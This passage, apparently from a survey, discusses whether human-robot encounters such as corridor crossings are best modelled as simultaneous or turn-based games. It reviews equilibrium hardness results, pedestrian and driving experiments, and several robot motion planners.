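### Writing a simultaneous move as a sequence

One can write any simultaneous choice as a sequence if the second mover doesn't learn what the first has done. In a tree diagram of the crossing, the robot moves first, and each of its two actions leads to a point where the visitor chooses. Game theorists join these two points into one *information set*, which means the visitor can't tell them apart and must use the same strategy at both. The visitor therefore has two pure strategies, as in the simultaneous model. If the points were not joined, the visitor could respond differently to each of the robot's actions and would have four pure strategies, as in a turn-taking model.

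Terry, Black and colleagues (2020), in *PettingZoo*, recommend on this basis that programmers write simulated environments so that agents act in turn. PettingZoo is a software library for training several learning agents together. In its model, one agent acts at each step, and an extra agent called the environment can carry out the consequences. Terry and colleagues prove that every game with simultaneous moves has an equivalent in this form, and that every game in this form has an equivalent with simultaneous moves.

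Their main argument is that programs usually execute moves one after another anyway, and that hiding this leads to errors. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, step towards the same square. The program handles Alice first because she comes first in a list, so she always gets the square. By the time the program carries out Bob's move, the observation he based it on is out of date. A widely used simulation called Cleanup had an error of this kind for years. Its agents clear waste from a river with beams that stop at the first dirty tile. If the program handled one particular agent first, that agent cleared the near tile and the other's beam went through to the far one. If the agents' labels were swapped, the far tile stayed dirty, even though the positions and actions were the same.

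The order of events also affects what agents learn. In a pursuit game with eight pursuers and thirty randomly moving evaders, the program moved the pursuers, then the evaders, and only then checked for captures. An evader could slip away after the pursuers had surrounded it, so their reward depended partly on luck. Terry and colleagues removed this randomness by swapping two lines of code, so that the program checked for captures before moving the evaders. The pursuers then learned to earn 22 percent more reward with one learning algorithm and 16 percent more with another. Some of that gain may reflect an easier task, since surrounded evaders could no longer escape.

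In a simulation of people and robots, the way the programmer uses the turns determines whether the agents' choices stay simultaneous. Terry and colleagues suggest giving each agent a new observation after the previous agent has acted. Bob's information is then up to date, but he also sees Alice's current action, which makes the game a turn-taking model. To keep the choices simultaneous, the program has to store Alice's action in a queue, show Bob the situation as it was before she chose, and carry out both actions afterwards. The library supports this, and Terry and colleagues don't consider it especially inconvenient. If the program instead updates the world immediately after the robot's move and shows the result to the simulated visitor, it has the same chained transition as POMCoP.

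Terry and colleagues write that their kind of error can't occur where time is continuous, as in the physical world, or in a simulation with enough delay in what agents observe. Their argument for turns is about how computers run games, and it gives no reason to think that a person in a corridor sees what a robot is about to do.

### The cost of solving the two kinds of game

In a strictly turn-based game, each state belongs to one agent, and only that agent's action has any effect there. If the agents' rewards are opposed, value iteration takes a maximum in one agent's states and a minimum in the other's. Littman notes that such games, which include backgammon and tic-tac-toe, always have a deterministic optimal policy, so neither agent needs to randomise. With simultaneous moves, value iteration has to solve a linear program for every state in every round, and the optimal policy often requires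 random choices. Writing the simultaneous game as a sequence with hidden moves does not make it easier to solve, because the second mover still has to choose without knowing the first move.

With general rewards, taking turns helps much less. Deng and colleagues prove that finding an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a single two-player table is already one of the hardest problems in PPAD, so adding states and future rewards leaves the problem in the same class.

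In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, no agent gains by deciding, before it sees the signal, to ignore it and follow its own policy. For a single table, a computer can find such an equilibrium quickly by linear programming. Daskalakis and colleagues show that in Markov games, if the policy has to be *stationary*, meaning that it uses the same rule in every period, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard. In an approximate equilibrium, no agent can gain more than a small fixed amount in any state. The problem is PPAD-hard even with only two agents who take turns and a discount factor of ½.

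Having agents take turns doesn't make the equilibrium easier to find. Only one agent acts in each state, so there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, and every coarse correlated equilibrium of a turn-based game is equivalent to a Nash equilibrium. The hardness proof builds a game from small groups of states. In each state, one agent chooses between 0 and 1, and the probability of choosing 1 represents a number. Daskalakis and colleagues set the rewards so that, in equilibrium, these numbers must approximately satisfy the equations of a circuit whose outputs can feed back into its inputs. Solving such circuits is known to be PPAD-complete, and anyone who could find the equilibrium quickly could also solve the circuit quickly.

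The problem becomes much easier if policies may depend on how many periods have passed. A program can then cut the game off at a distant last period, solve that period first and work backwards. If γ is 0.9, about 46 periods are enough to keep the error within 1 percent of the largest possible reward. In a turn-based game, the agent whose turn it is picks its best action, so the result is a Nash equilibrium without random choices. In a simultaneous game, the same procedure quickly finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, but playing it requires a signal that both agents can see.

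| Task | Turn-based game | Simultaneous-move game |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to a fixed policy | An ordinary MDP | An ordinary MDP |
| Two agents with opposed rewards | A maximum or minimum in each state; no randomising needed | A linear program in each state; often requires randomising |
| General rewards, policy may change with time | Working backwards gives a pure Nash equilibrium | Working backwards gives a coarse correlated equilibrium |
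| General rewards, stationary policy | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |

Daskalakis and colleagues also present an algorithm that learns such a time-dependent equilibrium when the agents don't know the game in advance. The number of practice runs it needs doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents, as it did for earlier algorithms with policies that depend only on the state and the period. But their upper bound on the number of runs grows with the tenth power of the number of periods, which for 46 periods is more than 10¹⁶. The algorithm may need far fewer runs in practice, but the bound is too large to guarantee that a robot could complete enough of them.

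The hardness results concern the worst cases of large games. The crossing is small enough to solve by hand, and robots often use search algorithms that look only a few moves ahead. The results also apply only to finding an equilibrium. A robot with a reliable, fixed model of the human needs only the best response in the first row of the table.

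## Which game people play when they move around each other

A planner can use an equilibrium to predict how a museum visitor will move only if people actually reach one. The choice between a simultaneous and a sequential model also depends on how people decide. Recordings of people walking, driving and pulling against each other provide some evidence on both points.

### Static and dynamic games on recorded walks

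*Understanding Human Avoidance Behavior* (Turnwald, Althoff and colleagues, 2016) compared three models of how two people pass each other. The *static game* is a simultaneous-move model, and the *dynamic game* is a turn-taking model. In the third model, called prediction-based, each person assumes the other will walk to the goal at a constant velocity and picks the best path given that prediction.

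Eight people, in four pairs, walked towards each other across a laboratory. Each side had three marked places, and both walkers knew all the start and goal positions. The researchers used 17 combinations of starts and goals, and the paths crossed in 10 of them. Each pair repeated every combination five or ten times, which gave 1,020 recorded paths.

These recorded paths were also the actions in the games. A walker could choose any path he or she had taken between the same two places, including paths from trials in which the partner was heading elsewhere. Each action is therefore an entire walk, and the game has only one period. If two paths would bring the walkers closer together than that pair had ever actually come, the model counts this as a collision and gives it an infinite penalty.

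Turnwald and colleagues combined each model with five cost functions from earlier research. They measured the fit with dynamic time warping, which compares the shapes of two paths while allowing for differences in pace. They calculated how far the model's pairs of paths, and all the other possible pairs, were from the pairs that people had actually walked together. A model passed the test for a combination of starts and goals if the median distance for its pairs was significantly smaller than that of the other pairs. The table gives the number of tests passed, out of 17.

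| What each walker minimises | Static game | Dynamic game, usual first arrival leads | Dynamic game, usual first arrival follows | Prediction-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the path | 17 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Curvature, weighted by distance from the goal | 16 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Walking time | 14 | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Time, acceleration and facing away from the goal | 13 | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| Straying from the goal or preferred speed, and closeness to the other person | 10 | 10 | 7 | 2 |

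The static game did better than the dynamic game with every cost function except one, where they tied. But its equilibria were not significantly closer to the real walks than the dynamic game's. Turnwald and colleagues suggest two reasons why the dynamic game may have passed fewer tests. It has fewer equilibria, which makes the statistics less certain. They also assigned the leader's role to the same person in every repetition of a combination, although the walkers may have swapped roles.

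The two games are also hard to tell apart because their predictions overlap. In the first four cost functions, the other person affects a player's cost only through collisions. The leader in the dynamic game takes the lowest-cost path that leaves the follower a way past, and the follower takes the lowest-cost path that avoids the leader. Neither would want to change paths after seeing the other's, so this outcome is also an equilibrium of the static game.

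In an example from the 2016 paper, two people meet on a pavement. Walking straight on costs 1, a small step to the right 2 and a large one 3, while steps to the left cost 4 or 5. The static game has four equilibria. In two of them, one person walks straight on and the other takes a large step to the right. In the other two, both take a small step to the same side, either right or left. If one person leads, only the equilibrium in which the leader walks straight on remains. The static game thus adds equilibria in which the two share the effort of avoiding each other. In earlier experiments that Turnwald and colleagues review, walkers did share this effort, but the one who passed first adjusted less.

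In the combination most like the museum crossing, both walkers crossed the area diagonally and their paths met in the middle. The dynamic game failed here with all five cost functions, whichever walker led, while the static game passed with two of them, path length and curvature. This is some evidence for simultaneous choice, although it comes from only four pairs of people.

The test is fairly easy to pass, because a model only has to do better than arbitrary pairs of recorded paths, many of which would have ended in a collision. However, the prediction-based model also looks for efficient paths without collisions, and it passed far fewer tests, so modelling how the two choices fit together seems to help somewhat. The test also pools all the equilibria of a game, so it doesn't show whether a model could predict who will go first, which a robot at a crossing needs to know.

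### Walkers behind screens

Researchers can distinguish the two games by controlling what people see. In *Minimal predicted distance* (Olivier, Marin and colleagues, 2012), 30 walkers crossed an area in pairs, with screens hiding each walker's early movements from the other. The minimal predicted distance is how close two people will come if neither changes speed or direction. Walkers adjusted only when this distance was less than about 1 metre, so they were responding to where the other person was heading, before any collision was close.

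Roy, Borzì and Habbal (2017), in *Pedestrian motion modelled by Fokker–Planck Nash games*, argue that a static game suits an experiment in which screens kept the walkers from exchanging information until late. They think the experiment by Turnwald and colleagues calls for a dynamic game because people could see each other throughout. They compared a static model with recordings from both experiments.

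Their model treats each walker's position as uncertain, and calculates how the probability of being in each place changes over time. Each walker p chooses a correction u to the preferred route for the whole walk in advance, and minimises

J₁ = G₁(u₁) + W(u₁, u₂)  and  J₂ = G₂(u₂) + W(u₁, u₂)

where G is the cost of making corrections and of missing the goal. W measures how much the two walkers' probable positions overlap, which makes it a measure of the risk of collision. Since W is the same for both, a program can find an equilibrium by minimising the single sum G₁ + G₂ + W. At the minimum, neither walker can gain by changing course alone. If walker 2 changes u₂, G₁ stays the same, so any reduction in J₂ would also reduce the sum, which is already as small as possible. The program in effect plans for both people at once, like the central planner in a game with a shared reward. There may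 be other equilibria that this method does not find.

For the screened walkers, the model predicted that one person would speed up just before the crossing point and slow down after it, and the recorded pair did the same. The match was less close for the walkers who could see each other throughout, because they left each other more room than the model predicted. Roy and colleagues attribute the extra room to the walkers responding to what they saw.

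This evidence supports the static game less than it seems to. Roy and colleagues compared the paths by eye, chose the weight of the collision risk themselves, and did not run a dynamic model for comparison. The screens hid only the approach, and people have little reason to avoid someone they haven't seen yet. Most of the avoidance must therefore have happened after the walkers came into view, when each could respond to the other. The walkers in the other experiment may also have left more room simply because they preferred it.

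The two studies also disagree. Roy and colleagues say that the walkers in continuous sight of each other were playing a dynamic game, but in the 2016 analysis a static game fitted the same recordings at least as well. The main problem may be that both studies treat the whole walk as one choice. *Collision Avoidance With Multiple Walkers* (Meerhoff, Pettré and colleagues, 2018) describes avoidance as a continuous loop in which both walkers perceive and act. A Markov game with short periods can approximate such a loop.

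### Telling an equilibrium player from a person

*Human-Like Motion Planning Based on Game Theoretic Decision Making* (Turnwald and Wollherr, 2018) describes a planner, built on the static game, that comes close to this. The planner replays the game throughout a walk, ten times a second in the main experiment, and looks for a new equilibrium each time. Turnwald and Wollherr tested it with a variation of the Turing test, in which people judge whether they are dealing with a human or a machine.

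In an online study, 227 people watched 24 short videos of simulated pedestrians. Some pedestrians followed paths recorded on a real pavement. The others followed the game-based planner, a planner based on *reciprocal velocity obstacles*, in which all agents avoid collisions by the same rule, or one based on *social forces*, which treats people as particles that repel each other. Participants judged the real paths to be human 71 percent of the time and those of the game-based planner 69 percent, a difference that was not significant. The figures for the other two planners were 43 and 30 percent.

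In the second study, 27 people wearing virtual-reality headsets walked across a room while a figure called Bill crossed their path. Bill either copied the movements of an experimenter in the same laboratory or followed one of two planners. The experimenter walked in every round so that participants could not tell from a draught whether Bill was copying a person. Participants also wore earplugs and heard music.

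| | Experimenter | Game-based planner | Reciprocal velocity obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be human | 66% | 60% | 30% |
| Discomfort (1 to 9) | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Lack of cooperation (1 to 9) | 2.7 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Average smallest distance | 1.04 m | 0.84 m | 0.98 m |

The six-point difference between the experimenter and the game-based planner was again not significant, although a study with 27 people could easily miss a small difference. Participants did find the game-based planner less pleasant to meet. Turnwald and Wollherr think this is because it came closer. In the paths they plotted, it also began to avoid the other person later than the experimenter did.

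The model by Roy and colleagues also left too little room, so the costs in these games may omit something that people care about. Adding a cost for closeness doesn't solve the problem by itself. The only cost function in the 2016 study that included one did worst, and its equilibria often put the walkers too far apart. It passed 15 tests instead of 10 when Turnwald and colleagues replaced the Nash equilibrium with *Pareto optimality*, which requires that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. A Nash equilibrium can be needlessly bad for both walkers, and real walkers may avoid such outcomes.

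Both studies show that replaying a static game can produce convincing movement, but neither tested a planner based on sequential choice, so a dynamic game might have produced it too.

### Games played with the hands

Two people walking past each other usually both want to get by without trouble. Players' interests conflict more sharply in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The only equilibrium is for both to defect.

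*Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) turned this game and a rope-pulling game into physical tasks in which players competed for control while trying to keep their effort low. Pairs of people mostly reached the Nash equilibrium, but when one person played both roles, one with each hand, they found the cooperative solution. The outcome therefore seems to depend on whether two separate people are choosing. This supports giving each agent its own reward function when interests conflict, because a planner that assumed a shared reward would have predicted cooperation in both cases.

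Braun and colleagues point out that players can reach an equilibrium without knowing any game theory. Populations of microorganisms can settle into one as successful variants spread. *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* (2021) attributes the equilibria people reach to trial-and-error learning. Q-learners like those in Littman's soccer experiment don't need to know the other player's rewards or work out a best response in advance.

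Even the order of moves can be impossible to tell from the final result. Suppose two people walk straight towards each other and want to pass with 60 centimetres between their paths. Each person's penalty is x² for stepping aside by x centimetres, plus m² if the gap is m centimetres too small. In the equilibrium of the static game, each steps aside by 20 centimetres.

If they take turns, each steps aside until their own step equals the part of the gap still missing. The first person moves 30 centimetres, which leaves 30 missing, and the second moves 15. The first then comes back to 22.5, the second goes out to 18.75, and after a few more rounds both are at about 20. They have reached the equilibrium of a simultaneous game by reacting to each other in turn, so someone who saw only their final positions couldn't tell whether they had taken turns or moved at the same time.

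A leader who could commit in advance would step aside by only 12 centimetres and leave the other person to move 24. Real walkers also split the effort unequally, but this could be because one person is in a hurry or finds it harder to change direction, so it isn't good evidence of a leader-follower game either.

Roy and colleagues provide a real example of the same problem. One of their four test cases came from an experiment in which one of the two walkers did not react to the other. Only the second walker had anything to decide, yet the computed equilibrium resembled the recorded paths. In that equilibrium, one player kept going, as the unresponsive walker had done.

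### Turning in front of an oncoming car

An experiment can test how people decide, and not just what they decide, by changing what one agent does while the other is still deciding. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, did this with 19 people in a driving simulator. The drivers waited behind a truck to turn left. When the truck moved away, they saw an automated car 80 metres away coming towards them, and had to turn in front of it or let it pass. The car had the right of way and would arrive in 4.5 or 5.5 seconds if its speed stayed the same.

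After a quarter of a second, the car sometimes performed a *nudge*, braking for one second and then accelerating back to its original speed, or the reverse. This changed its arrival time by only about a quarter of a second. Over 3,800 decisions, braking made drivers significantly more likely to turn first, while accelerating had no detectable effect. Drivers who cared only about the time available would have responded about equally to both.

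The drivers could not have known about the nudge when the car appeared, so their decisions must have depended on what they saw afterwards. Zgonnikov and colleagues explain the results with a *drift-diffusion model*, in which a driver accumulates noisy evidence about the car's distance and time of arrival, and acts when the total reaches a threshold. The version that fitted best started with a bias towards going. Many drivers did start pressing the accelerator while the truck still hid the car, so the researchers had to leave out the response times for 30 percent of the decisions to go.

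The accumulation model describes this better than a static game or a simple turn-taking model, because it lets the driver use each new piece of information as it arrives, after the reaction delay discussed earlier. In a static game, the driver would choose once, from what was visible when the car appeared. In a turn-taking model with the car as leader, the driver would know the car's whole manoeuvre before choosing. But the accumulation model covers only one side of the encounter. The car followed a fixed script and did not respond to the driver, so the experiment could not show how two people settle who goes first.

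Recordings of real traffic do include both sides, but those that Li and colleagues analysed don't clearly support one order of choice. Some merging planners still assume a sequence, such as the leader-follower planner by Sadigh and colleagues and another that, according to Turnwald and Wollherr, treats merging as a dynamic game. The designers chose to assume a sequence, so these planners aren't evidence of how drivers choose.

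### From people to robots

In most of these experiments, people met other people or believed that they might. Turnwald and colleagues acknowledge that people may react differently to a robot, but they expect some of the results to carry over because people readily attribute intentions even to moving geometric shapes. In the driving experiment, by contrast, the drivers knew that the oncoming car was automated and could see that its seats were empty. But the experiment included no human-driven car for comparison, so it doesn't show whether people treat the two kinds of car differently.

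Bill had a human body and a human name, which may have led participants to judge his movements as human. Turnwald and Wollherr suggest repeating the study with a robot-like figure. That would show whether the same movements still look human on a robot, and whether people give way to it as they did to Bill. They also cite an experiment in which people preferred a real robot to keep a larger distance, even though they sometimes found this unnatural. A museum robot that copied human walkers exactly might therefore come closer to visitors than they would like.

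## Planning a robot's moves in a Markov game

A museum robot has about a second to choose its move at a crossing, usually without information about which equilibrium, if any, the visitor has in mind. Lo and colleagues designed their planner to work without this information. It predicts people's moves with a fixed human model and picks the robot's best response. When a collision is close, it instead plans for the worst moves people could make.

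### Caution in the last period

The planner treats an encounter as a game that ends once the robot and the person can both head straight for their goals without spoiling each other's plans. If n is the last period before that point, the planner looks for the sequence of robot actions that maximises

E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ] + min_b Q(sₙ, aₙ, b)

The sum runs over the periods before n, r is the robot's reward, and E is the average over the human model's predictions. In period n, the planner assumes the person's most harmful action instead of averaging. *Maximin planning*, which chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, would assume the most harmful action in every period. Lo and colleagues consider this unnecessary because people's earlier actions can delay the robot, but the collision can happen only in the last period.

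The crossing table shows the difference. Suppose that one visitor in ten goes ahead, and that the robot can also turn off early and pass behind the visitor. Passing behind loses 2.5 seconds if the visitor walks on as predicted and 4 if the visitor turns back. A planner that compares only average losses chooses to go, because going loses 2 seconds on average, and it collides with one visitor in ten. A maximin planner compares the worst cases, 3 seconds for waiting at the crossing and 4 for passing behind, so it waits, which loses 2.9 seconds on average. The planner by Lo and colleagues rules out going because of the possible collision, then chooses passing behind over waiting because its expected loss is smaller.

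Every second, the 2021 version searches through possible futures as follows:

1. It samples what each person might do in the next second, using the human model and everything that has happened so far.
2. It lists five options for the robot, or eight if a collision threatens. They include turning at normal speed, turning at 0.3 metres per second, yielding as a person would, and speeding up slightly to pass in front.
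3. For each option, it checks whether a person could cause a collision by changing speed within a set limit. If so, it discards the option and every future that begins with it.
4. For each remaining option, it moves the robot and all the people forward by one second, and averages the robot's reward over the sampled human actions.
5. It picks the most promising future found so far, judged by the reward up to that point and the straight-line distance still to go, and repeats the steps from there.

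The search stops when time runs out or when it has looked four periods ahead. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan, observes what people did, and starts a new search. Eight options in each of four periods would make 4,096 plans, so Lo and colleagues limit the search to fewer than 1,000 *nodes*, or simulated situations. The 2019 version looked three periods ahead and used fewer than 500 nodes. On average, people react to a possible collision about 2.5 seconds in advance, so a robot that looks four seconds ahead can adjust before they do.

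This is a simultaneous-move model, because the planner samples the human actions before it considers any option for the robot.

The average in the formula can be very rough. In 2019, Lo and colleagues used one sample of human actions for every period except the last, where they used ten. With one sample, the planner treats the most likely action as certain. If one visitor in ten goes ahead, it assumes that the visitor will yield and values going at 0 instead of −2. The check in the third step then has to detect the visitors who go ahead.

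The worst-case term has the form of a turn-taking model, because the imagined person picks the most harmful reply to each robot action, like the child who could see which side the robot had chosen. The robot doesn't have to believe that anyone can see its current action, because the precaution works whether or not they can. Letting the imagined person know the action can only make the robot more careful here. In POMCoP and the driving planners, the simulated person used that knowledge to stay out of the machine's way, which made risky actions look safe.

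*Dynamic Chess*, by Kunz, Kingston and colleagues, models sword fighting as a Markov game and tests its planner with a simulated robot arm. The attacker chooses one of five attacks, and the robot chooses a block after learning which attack is coming. The planner chooses blocks that tend to leave the attacker badly placed for the next attack, assuming the worst about future attacks. Its assumption that the robot knows the current attack is optimistic, because a real robot would have to recognise the attack from the first part of the swing.

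### Aggressive, cautious and reciprocal pedestrians

Lo and colleagues put a robot in a public atrium to find out how people would treat it, and questioned them afterwards. The robot slowed down only when a collision was imminent. Some people coordinated with it as they would with another pedestrian. Others kept well away, and some of them said this was because they couldn't predict what the robot would do. A third group cut in front of it, and some of them felt strongly that the robot should have waited.

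The researchers turned these responses into three simulated types. *Reciprocal* pedestrians try to keep everyone's total delay low and expect others to do the same, so whoever would arrive later yields. *Cautious* pedestrians plan for the worst case, and *aggressive* ones expect everyone else to do whatever suits them. In every test, the planner predicted everyone would be reciprocal.

In the 2021 paper's first test, the robot crossed paths with one pedestrian in each of 100 trials. If neither had adjusted to the other, they would have reached the crossing point within a second of each other. There were no collisions. The table shows how often the robot had to slow to its emergency speed of 0.3 metres per second, and how much time it lost compared with driving straight to its goal.

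| Pedestrian | Trials with emergency slowing | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 74% | 1.60 s |
| Cautious | 30% | 1.09 s |
| Reciprocal | 21% | 0.66 s |

The robot used the same planner in every row. It predicted reciprocal pedestrians correctly, but its delay more than doubled with aggressive ones. Lo and colleagues conclude that errors in the human model contribute greatly to delay, although aggressive pedestrians would probably delay even a robot that predicted them correctly.

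In the second test, the robot met three pedestrians of random types in 20 trials.

| Planner | First plan included slowing | Robot slowed | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin in every period | 100% | 100% | 4.95 s |
| Averages, with a safety check when acting | 30% | 100% | 3.35 s |
| Averages, with the worst case in the last period | 85% | 100% | 3.22 s |

None of the three collided. The new planner lost 35 percent less time than the maximin planner, which slowed down early in every trial. The new planner's average delay was only 0.13 seconds shorter than that of the planner in the second row. Both planners' delays varied by more than half a second, so with 20 trials the difference could easily be chance. Lo and colleagues also report that their planner avoided 55 percent of unexpected slowing, which appears to mean percentage points. The robot slowed in every trial with either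 planner, but its first plan left out the slowing in 70 percent of trials with the safety-check planner and in 15 percent with the new one. Including the slowing in the first plan may still help a robot move smoothly.

The planner in the second row models the encounter as a Markov game, but that did not keep the robot safe by itself. The planner follows the best response to the human model, and an emergency check overrides it when a collision is possible within the next second. Lo and colleagues compare it to planners that imitate people, such as the one by Turnwald and Wollherr. They write that, without the check, the planner in the second row would have collided in 70 percent of the trials. It also slowed down without having planned to in 70 percent of the trials, so they may have counted each of those slowdowns as a collision.

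The absence of collisions is also less impressive than it sounds. A collision here means that the robot comes within 0.8 metres of someone while moving faster than 0.3 metres per second, so touching a person at that speed would not count. The planner discards every action that could lead to a collision if people change speed within the set limit, so the result is close to guaranteed as long as the simulated pedestrians keep to that limit. The 2019 paper acknowledges that its guarantee depends on knowing what people are able to do, which only tests with real people can check. It also excludes people who deliberately block the robot.

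The same paper warns against testing a planner on simulated humans who resemble its own human model. The three types only partly avoid this problem. They decide differently who should yield, but the same pedestrian simulator produces both their movements and the planner's predictions.

The planners in the table all assume simultaneous moves or guard against the worst case. None of them models turn-taking, so Lo and colleagues argued for their central claim but didn't test it. A chained planner with the same safety check would probably have avoided collisions too, but it might have lost more time by driving into crossings that it predicted people would leave free.

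### Working out which equilibrium a person is heading for

A robot can also choose among equilibria by watching what the person does. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, study tasks in which a person and a robot share a space but have separate goals. They call this *parallel play*, a term from psychology for children who play beside each other but not together. In their task, two simulated arms on a table, one the robot's and one a person's, each pick up an object and carry it to its destination.

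The planner considers eight movements for each arm, including staying still, and simulates all 64 combinations. Each agent's penalty for a combination is the time that agent needs, or infinity if the arms collide. The planner finds all the pure Nash equilibria and drops any that are worse for both agents than another equilibrium. Several often remain, such as one where the robot reaches first and another where the person does.

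The planner ranks these equilibria by multiplying two probabilities. The first comes from a *norm* that favours whichever agent can finish soonest. The second comes from the person's *personality*, which is a tendency towards equilibria that favour either the robot or the person. To estimate the personality, the planner compares the person's movements so far with each equilibrium it found at the start. The probability of an equilibrium is proportional to exp(−λd), where d is the distance between the person's path and the equilibrium's path, and λ sets how strongly distance counts. Once the arms have moved, the old equilibria are out of date, so the planner carries over only the personality and applies it to the new ones.

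Suppose the visitor's first steps at the museum crossing are on average 0.1 metres from the path in which the visitor goes first, and 0.4 metres from the path in which the robot goes first. With λ = 5 per metre, the weights are 0.61 and 0.14, so the probability that the visitor means to go first is 0.82. If the norm favours the robot going first by two to one, the combined probability is 0.69, and the robot should still plan to go second.

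Bansal and colleagues compared this planner with three others in 30 trials against a simulated person. A *defensive* robot, which planned for the worst case, was the safest and slowest. A *selfish* robot, which always chose the equilibrium that suited it best, caused the most *safety stops*, in which the simulation halted both arms to prevent a collision. A third robot followed only the norm. The robot that inferred personality was slightly faster than the selfish one and had fewer safety stops than any except the defensive one.

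The results were different when six real people controlled their arm with a gamepad. The robot that inferred personality had the most safety stops, contrary to the researchers' prediction. With the defensive and selfish robots, stops became rarer from trial to trial, probably because people learned what to expect and kept clear. With the inferring robot, stops increased at first and then levelled off. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found it harder to adapt to this robot because its behaviour wasn't fixed. The robot also acted faster than people could, so the easiest response to the selfish robot may have been to wait.

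The selfish robot behaves like a leader in this task. It takes its quickest path and relies on the person to avoid it, as a leader-follower planner would if the robot went first. The pilot therefore also compares, with real people, a leader and a robot that tries to coordinate as an equal. The leader had fewer safety stops and took about as long as the coordinating robot. This is weak evidence, because the pilot had six participants and no significance tests, but it suggests that people can make a leader-follower model accurate by learning to follow.

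### Pushing on the same handle

When a person and a robot hold the same object, their actions affect each other continuously, and time does not divide naturally into periods. *Differential games* model such cases by replacing the transition from one period to the next with an equation for the rate at which the state changes.

*Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction* (Li, Carboni and colleagues, 2019) combines such a game with an *observer*, a program that estimates how the user is controlling the movement. *Ask this robot for a helping hand* (Drnach and Ting, 2019) explains the task. A person moves a handle at the end of a robot arm to a target, and the arm can also push the handle. The robot compares the expected motion with the actual motion, uses the difference to estimate how the person responds to errors, and adjusts its own pushing.

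A simplified version in one dimension shows how this works. Let x be the distance from the target, and suppose that the handle's velocity is the sum of the two pushes. The person pushes towards the target with strength k₂x and the robot with k₁x. The robot wants to keep the total of q·x² + (its own push)² over time as small as possible, where q is how much it cares about the error. Its best response is

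k₁ = √(k₂² + q) − k₂

With q = 1, a robot working alone uses k₁ = 1. If the person weighs error against effort in the same proportion, k₁ and k₂ are both 0.58 in equilibrium. When the handle is 10 centimetres from the target, the robot therefore expects the handle to move at about 11.5 centimetres per second. If the handle moves at only 7.8, the person's k₂ must be about 0.2, and the robot raises k₁ to 0.82. The robot lowers k₁ again if the person's k₂ increases.

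The robot can also make the task harder. If q is −0.5, the robot prefers a larger error, and against a person with k₂ = 1 it uses k₁ = −0.29. It pushes the handle gently away from the target, but the handle still reaches it. Drnach and Ting describe how the real controller helped healthy people who were too weak for the task and began to compete with them as they improved. Drnach and Ting think this could be useful in physical training, where people may stop trying if a machine helps too much.

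In this model, each agent's push depends only on the present state, not on the other's current push. The simplified equations assume that people respond to the state without delay, so they don't account for reaction time. They also assume that a person plans indefinitely far ahead. The controller in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (Hafs, Farr and colleagues) instead predicts the user's control over a limited planning horizon.

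Some evidence suggests that people model each other in this way. In two experiments with 48 participants each, pairs of people moved a shared cursor, and the researchers made either the cursor or the target jump. *Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions* concludes that even people's rapid involuntary corrections took their partner into account.

Such exact formulas require linear motion and quadratic costs, so they can't handle a car's steering or a penalty for collisions. *Iterative linear-quadratic* solvers handle these by approximation. They start from a guess of everyone's path, solve a linear-quadratic approximation of the game around those paths, and repeat from the new paths until these stop changing. This works for several agents at once, but the solution depends on the first guess. If the robot passes first in that guess, it will probably pass first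 in the solution. Bansal and colleagues note the same limitation in an earlier driving planner, whose local approximation found only one equilibrium.

### Comparing simultaneous and leader-follower planners

The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) recommends a Nash equilibrium for merging and roundabouts, where road users respond to each other, and a leader-follower model for cases where one road user clearly commits first. The survey adds that a leader-follower planner must also predict the follower's intentions and response delay.

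In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026) tested both kinds of planner on two one-tenth-scale cars at a crossing. Each planner predicted 1.5 seconds ahead and chose an acceleration that balanced speed, effort and the risk of collision. The simultaneous planner minimised the sum of both cars' cost functions, as Roy and colleagues did for walkers.

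| Planners in the two cars | Result with the physical cars |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous, equal distances | Both stop and stay stopped |
| Simultaneous, one car 20 cm closer | One passes first |
| One leader and one follower | The leader passes first |
| Two leaders | Collision |
| Two followers | Both stop |

The published algorithm keeps the first of several equally good joint actions it finds. If both cars examine their own options starting with braking, each will choose the solution in which it waits. When both cars wait, either could gain by going, so the result may not be an equilibrium.

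The two leaders show the conflict that Geary and Gouk described. In simulation, one leader gave way, and Kataria and colleagues call that outcome safe, but the cars' centres came within 2.3 centimetres of each other, which would be a crash for cars of that size. Kataria and colleagues attribute the physical collision to errors in the cars' estimates of position and speed. Neither planner took longer than 0.8 milliseconds to make a decision, so computing time was no obstacle. The experiment shows how each planner fails when it meets a copy of itself, but it involved no people, so it doesn't show which planner people would find easier to deal with.

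Some recent models treat the roles as adjustable. Franceschi, Pedrocchi and Beschi use game theory to decide whether the person or the robot should lead during physical contact (*Human–Robot Role Arbitration via Differential Game Theory*). *Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025) has a parameter that sets how the person and robot share the effort of avoiding each other. At 0.05, the person walks straight to the goal while the robot makes a long detour; at 0.5, their efforts are more equal. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), a simulated driver begins as the follower but can start to lead after seeing how the robot car behaves.

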